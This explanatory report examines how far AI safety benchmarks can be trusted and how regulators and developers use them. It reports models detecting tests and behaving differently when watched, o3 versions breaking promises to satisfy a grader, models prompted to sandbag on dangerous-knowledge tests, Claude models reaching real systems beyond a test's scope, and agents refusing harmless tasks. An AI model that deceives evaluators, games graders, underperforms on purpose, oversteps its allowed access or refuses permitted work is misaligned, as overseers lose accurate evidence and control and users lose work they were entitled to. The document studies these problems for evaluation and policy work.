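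Changing only the effort setting more than tripled GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The number of attempts also matters. A model with a 2% chance of completing an attack will usually fail a test that allows one try, but a criminal who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success.

Prompts that work well on one model may work badly on another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about transcripts to measure how well the models can tell tests from real use. They found that a fixed set of five questions, which earlier researchers had chosen using GPT-4.1, understated some newer models' ability. Choosing the questions separately for each model raised scores by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

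Better prompts may not help if a model deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would then understate what it can do.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will overstate how safe it is in use.

Li and colleagues gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, to rate by how test-like they seemed. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones. The study did not include the latest models, such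 as GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the result depends on where the real transcripts came from. In a separate experiment, all six models judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

Li and colleagues also summarise several measurements from 2025:

- Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.
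- Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs on tests of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims.
- Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.

The AUROC figures from the two years come from different sets of transcripts, so they do not show how much awareness grew. Counts of how often models mention being tested give only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking models directly can overstate awareness, because a model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question while it is working. EvalDetectBench therefore measures whether models can recognise tests, not how often they do so unprompted.

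There is some evidence that awareness affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to awareness.

Even an imperfect ability to detect tests could badly distort a model's safety score. Suppose a model classifies 90% of test prompts and 20% of real conversations as tests. It gives a harmful answer in one of every 1,000 conversations it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 in the test and 1 in 1,250 in real use, eight times as high. A test of 12,000 prompts would have a 30% chance of finding no failures.

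Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because it may think its actions have no consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online.

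### Models that aim for the grade

A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to do what its developer wants, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts will get a high score from the grader that rates its answers. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so an ordinary safety test cannot distinguish them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The team then gave both copies a coding task that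 they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The later version followed the supposed grader much more closely. The trend was similar for harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve a grader, so the models were not just becoming more obedient in general.

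The later version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted something else, so a developer who saw only the 9% figure might overestimate its honesty. A good score on an honesty test is weak evidence about a model like this, because the model may expect honesty to be rewarded in the test but not elsewhere.

These were experimental versions of an old model, and safety training might have changed the result. The researchers implanted the beliefs, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because models can recognise that as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one such conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

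### Failures too rare to appear

Even if the bank's test is realistic and the model behaves consistently, 12,000 prompts may be too few to reveal a rare failure. If each trial is independent and has probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest failure rate that would still give a perfect score 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

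Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval after a test without failures:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that the bound allows in a billion similar uses |
|---|---|---|
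| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 250,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The bank's chatbot might never fail, but a perfect score on 12,000 prompts cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 4,000. The first row applies to a single AILuminate category, which has 1,000 prompts.

"Similar uses" here means requests like those in the test, all of which invite harm. If only one in 1,000 of the bank's conversations contains such a request, a billion conversations include a million of them, and the bound allows 250 failures.

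Two common flaws weaken the bound. If the grader misses 20% of violations, 12,000 clean verdicts provide only as much evidence as 9,600 from a perfect grader, and the bound rises to 1 in 3,200. If the designers wrote the prompts as 12 versions of each of 1,000 templates, and all the versions of a template pass or fail together, the test contains only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1 in 333.

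The rule also assumes that users draw their requests at random from the same pool as the testers, but attackers do not. Even if an attacker did, and the true rate were 1 in 4,000, sending 12,000 prompts would give a 95% chance of finding one that worked. The attacker could then reuse, improve or publish it. An attacker who adapts to the system, as PRISM Eval's software did, would need far fewer attempts.

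Records of past activity can be a much larger sample than a benchmark, but they are hard to interpret. After finding the four hacking incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

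The rate of about one in 120 million, which is four divided by 481 million, is a poor guide to the risk because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little chance to reach a real system. A search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a group with internet access that included the fourth incident. That incident dated from January, but the company found it only in August.

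### What safety tests do well

Several uses of a safety test depend on fewer of the five premises. For example, a developer can run the same prompts before and after an update to check whether the update made the model less safe. Unrealistic prompts matter less here because both versions are tested on the same ones.

Suppose the number of violations in 12,000 answers rises from 60 to 120 after an update. With a perfect grader, chance would typically change the difference by about 13 (the square root of 60 + 120), so a rise of 60 is clear evidence of a problem. With a grader that misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, the number of flags would rise from 287 to about 334. Chance could change that difference by about 25, so the developer might dismiss a rise of 47. Having people read the answers flagged only after the update would show whether violations had really increased.

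If two chatbots answer the same prompts about self-harm and people confirm that one gives five times as many dangerous replies, a buyer has good reason to choose the other. The comparison covers only the harms in the test, and the buyer should also check that the safer chatbot still answers harmless questions.

Tests provide the strongest evidence when they reveal a danger, because a few failures can disprove a claim that a model never behaves in a certain way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

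The nine runs showed a real danger that even 12,000 clean answers could not have ruled out. These runs are less useful for estimating how often the model would do this elsewhere. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The institute had also deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

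### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer can combine many tests with other evidence in a longer argument about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for several kinds of catastrophe. One section covers misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, and focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2.

Much of that section depends on its opening claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the tests and monitoring Anthropic relies on. If the claim is true, the absence of serious misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests is good evidence that the models are not severely misaligned, but a dangerous model with strong covert capabilities could have produced the same results. Anthropic acknowledges among the section's limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger,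 and evaluation awareness more widespread, than it believes.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. METR based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

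They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change in response to the company's feedback.

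*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence so that other scientists can judge it. METR agreed with Anthropic, but little of that agreement rested on the safety tests, and an outsider who read only that they agreed would not know this.

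A safety argument based on limited capabilities also weakens as models become more capable. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimated, they would have grown about 2.5-fold between mid-July and early December.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covered the danger that AI could greatly speed up its own development. METR had much more access this time, including extensive private data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

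## Using standard tests in regulation and release decisions

A test can be good enough for one regulatory purpose and far too weak for another. If a model scores 40% on a test of hacking skill, an official could order a closer inspection, accept the score as part of the developer's argument that the model is safe, fine the developer for breaking a rule, or publish the score for buyers.

Suppose a regulator uses a test to screen 200 models, 20 of which are dangerous. The test flags 19 of the dangerous models and 36 of the 180 harmless ones. It works well as a trigger for inspection, because officials can examine 55 models instead of 200 and miss only one dangerous model. But it would be poor grounds for a ban, since 36 of the 55 banned models would be harmless.

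| Use | Error to worry about most | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering closer scrutiny | Missing a dangerous model | A cheap measure that rarely misses one, even if it raises many false alarms |
| Supporting a safety case | Taking a failure to find danger as proof that there is none | Strong efforts to bring out the model's abilities, realistic conditions, and other evidence besides tests |
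| Proving compliance | Clearing or punishing the wrong company | A precise method with known error rates, which a second laboratory can repeat |
| Informing buyers | Steering them to the wrong product | Tasks like the buyer's own, the same conditions for every product, and margins of error |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It requires the strongest evidence from a test, because the developer usually wants to show that a danger is absent, and even thousands of passed trials do not rule out rare failures.

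### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions benchmarks in several places, but it names no particular test and sets no passing score. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, list the main references:

- **Article 15** covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These must be accurate, robust and secure, and the European Commission is to encourage benchmarks for measuring this.
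- **Article 51 and Annex XIII** use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk".
- **Articles 58, 66 and 68** give supervised trial schemes, a board of national representatives and a panel of scientists a part in developing benchmarks.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk, which it defines as models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. In practice, the first test is computing power. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results, the model's size and its number of business users.

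Benchmarks are useful here because the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to ability. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, well over the 10²⁵ threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. A regulator who looked only at computation would have picked out Llama and missed DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek reported that its base model beat Llama's on most of the benchmarks it ran.

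Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. It lists benchmarks as one option alongside methods such as adversarial testing and trials with human participants. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes, the Code requires evaluations to have three properties:

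- **Internal validity:** the result reflects the model's ability and not, say, a bug or leaked answers.
- **External validity:** the result holds outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** other people can repeat the test and get a similar result.

The Code therefore sets requirements for the quality of the evidence and leaves the choice of test to the developer.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards are in place first. Lewis Silkin (2026) lists the new high-risk dates. ComplexDiscovery reported in the summer that the date for enforcement by the Commission's AI Office had not changed.

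| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's full enforcement role |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products that already have EU safety rules |

### Harmonised standards and ISO/IEC standards

The missing standards matter because the Act's own requirements are vague. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. A harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can fill in the details. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. An authority can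 still challenge this "presumption of conformity", but it has to show why the presumption is wrong.

A test inside a harmonised standard would therefore matter far more than the same test on a leaderboard. If the test were flawed, it could still protect every company that passed it.

International standards from ISO and IEC do not create this presumption by themselves. Most of those relevant to testing also govern the process more than the result:

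| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | How a laboratory shows that it is competent, including its records, validation of methods and treatment of uncertainty | Which tests to run |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | How to measure and report the performance of models that sort things into classes | How accurate is accurate enough |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | A list of qualities that an AI system may need, such as robustness | How to weigh one against another |
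| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | How to apply general software testing methods to AI | The questions and the passing score |

Two laboratories could follow all four standards, test the same chatbot with different questions and reach opposite conclusions. The standards would still help an official find out why, because both laboratories would have recorded what they did.

### The Joint Research Centre's critique

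Eriksson and her colleagues work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, but they wrote in their own names. They reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticised benchmarks, and grouped the problems into nine categories, from poor documentation to dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

One of their examples shows how a good score could mislead a medical regulator. A model that scored well at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays was really detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. The model could therefore miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, because they have no drain.

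Regulation can also reverse a developer's incentives, because a company that would normally advertise high scores may want low ones on tests that could trigger extra rules for dangerous models. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while maintaining their scores on harmless ones. An official who checked only general tests would have missed this.

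The review concludes that benchmarks are "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of the assurances policymakers want. The evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, because the reviewers started from well-cited critical papers and followed the citations. Their collection therefore shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. Their conclusion also applies mainly to safety cases and proof of compliance, since a flawed benchmark can still be a useful trigger for inspection.

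As a remedy, they propose a standard way to judge whether a benchmark deserves trust, which they consider more urgent than standard benchmarks. They warn officials against using citation counts for this, because a test can become popular just by appearing alongside a successful model.

### Guidance from NIST

The US standards agency NIST has begun writing advice of this kind. It introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is voluntary and covers three stages: choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The international network's guidance still cited the draft in July.

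The network's document builds on the draft and gives more detail on some points. For example, testers should always score different models in the same way, but may need to prompt them differently to find out the most each can do. The document doesn't cover how to interpret results, test safeguards, or measure what a model tends to do, though a safety decision may depend on all three.

Princeton University researchers told NIST that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Suppose a company buys an agent that completes 80% of invoices correctly. If it always fails on the same unusual 20%, staff can handle those themselves. But if it has an 80% chance of getting each invoice right, it will get five in a row right only about a third of the time, and staff will have to check everything.

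NIST's other projects serve different uses of tests:

- **Buyers:** NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation during procurement.
- **Custom tests:** a draft called AI 200-2 helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).
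- **Hidden data:** PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a scheme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both pictures and text.
- **Dangerous skills:** FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI made with NIST's AI centre to help agencies judge a model's risk.
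- **Uplift:** NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much AI improves what a person can do, which a benchmark of the model alone cannot measure.

### When governments test the same models

The international network, whose members come from nine countries and the EU, has also run joint tests. Its third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests.

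The first, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Two other models judged the results, and people who knew the language judged them separately.

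| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 46% | 23% |
| Range across languages | 33% to 57% | 14% to 35% |

Model B did not necessarily do harm in the 77% of tasks it failed, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and sometimes if it could not work the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in these ways. In Farsi, the models often started a harmful task but could not finish it. Canada's testers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

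The two model judges also disagreed with the human judges, one in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Many of these disagreements were about what counted as harm. If an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people tended to fail it for partly complying, while a model might pass it because the harm was incomplete. The models were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter.

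Human testers also sometimes disagreed about whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some gave every case a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to judge. Even the English pass rate for Model A differs between the national reports, at 57.1% in Canada's and 60% in France's.

Suppose a law had required a pass rate of at least 50%. Model A passed 57.1% of 156 tasks, with a 95% margin of error of about 7.8 points, so nobody could be confident that it complied. The definition of harm could also be disputed.

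The UK led the second set of tests, which measured hacking skill. With Australia and the EU's AI Office, it ran two open models on two benchmarks, making ten attempts per task and changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. With the standard prompt, one model solved 67.5% of tasks on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, and the other solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Both benchmarks are meant to measure hacking skill, so a rule that referred to hacking skill without specifying a benchmark would mean very little.

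Other settings mattered less than the testers expected. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. One task contained the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The report's detailed analysis and summary also differ on which of two models did worse at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes output more random. Specialist testers can make such mistakes, so a rule that relies on their results should allow time for someone to check them.

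The exercise is weak evidence about current agents because the models were old and the main safety results came from a single run per language. Its purpose was to learn how hard it is to repeat a test across borders, and it is much better evidence about that.

### Three state laws that prescribe no test

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, such as help with making weapons that could kill many people. The laws require large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks, but they don't name a benchmark or set a passing score.

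| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Required benchmark | None | None | None |
| Who chooses the risk thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

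DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit. In Illinois, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model and describe how much outside evaluators were involved, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check that the developer complies with the law's requirements for frameworks. An auditor could find that a company promised to test for hacking skill and never did. But if the company ran an easy test exactly as promised, the law sets no score that the auditor could require it to meet.

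Not requiring a specific test still has advantages. If a legislature had written SWE-bench Verified into a law in 2025, it would have needed to amend the law within a year, after OpenAI found that many of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare what companies promise. The weakness of this approach is that companies with the lowest standards can most easily keep their promises.

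### Release thresholds in developers' frameworks

Several developers had written such frameworks before any law required them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, shows how a test result feeds into a release decision:

1. OpenAI describes a dangerous level of ability in words. A model reaches the "High" level in biology, for example, if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.
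2. It runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached that level.
3. If a model reaches one of these scores, specialists can investigate further, for example with expert red-teaming or trials with human participants.
4. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High level. The score works as a trigger, which is the best use of a benchmark.

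Tests with thresholds like these are most useful when models do badly on them. If a model cannot answer basic questions about growing a virus, it probably cannot guide a novice through the whole process. Once models get nearly everything right, the test cannot settle whether they are dangerous, because answering questions is easier than helping somebody succeed in a laboratory.

When tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, a developer can act as if the model has it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards against biological and similar weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, without definitive evidence that the model had reached its High capability level. This approach is cautious, but stricter filters also block some legitimate biologists.

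The alternative is to rely on people's judgement. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability, and Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The employees knew the model and the work well, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it, and no outsider could repeat the survey. An outside review like METR's can partly make up for this if the reviewers see enough of the evidence.

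A developer can also build a harder test, but that takes time, and a company with a finished model has a strong incentive not to wait.

### Fixed thresholds or expert judgement

With a fixed threshold, every company knows in advance what it has to achieve. Officials can apply the threshold quickly, treat competitors alike and defend the decision in court. But companies can also aim for exactly that threshold, and luck can decide the result when a score is close to it.

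Suppose a rule bans any model that completes 20 or more of 100 dangerous tasks. A model with a true success rate of 22% should fail, but it has a 28% chance of completing fewer than 20. If its developer can run it on three independent versions of the test and submit the lowest score, the chance of passing rises to 62%.

The regulator could require the whole 95% margin of error to be below 20%, so that a model passes only if it completes 13 tasks or fewer. The model with a true rate of 22% would then pass about 2% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 17%, which is within the limit, would pass only 18% of the time. A longer test would reduce both errors. With a short one, the regulator has to decide whether the public or the developer bears more of the risk of a wrong result.

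This arithmetic doesn't help if the model underperforms on purpose, or if the tasks no longer resemble the real danger. Experts can respond to both problems by reading transcripts and asking for another test. They can also take account of safeguards that a score doesn't reflect, and notice when a model failed because of a misnamed file.

When decisions rest on expert judgement, a company may not know what the experts require, and the public may not know why they approved a model. Two panels could treat similar models differently. A regulator that depends on companies for access and technical knowledge may also become too trusting of them, which is hard to detect when the standard is vague.

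A fixed number therefore seems best for starting a process, with the final decision left to judgement. The EU's rule on computing power works roughly this way, since crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the developer can contest. The same approach could work for a benchmark if officials had to give written reasons, meet a deadline and allow an appeal. Basing the final decision on a fixed score alone makes more sense when the property is narrow and easy to measure, such as how often a system misreads a printed number, and an independent laboratory can repeat the test.

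### Questions to ask before writing a benchmark into a rule

- What will happen to a model because of its score, and is a missed danger or a false alarm the worse mistake?
- Will developers want a high score or a low one? How would officials notice deliberate underperformance?
- Does a failure mean that the model did harm, refused a harmless request or could not use its tools?
- Has a second laboratory repeated the results, and how far apart were the two?
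- How often do the graders disagree with people, and does this vary by language?
- If the margin of error crosses the threshold, does the developer pass or fail?
- How many attempts may a developer make, and must it report all of them?
- Which changes to a model or its safeguards require a new test?
- Who can correct or replace the benchmark, how quickly, and what applies in the meantime?
- What other evidence may a developer submit, and how can it or a member of the public challenge the decision?
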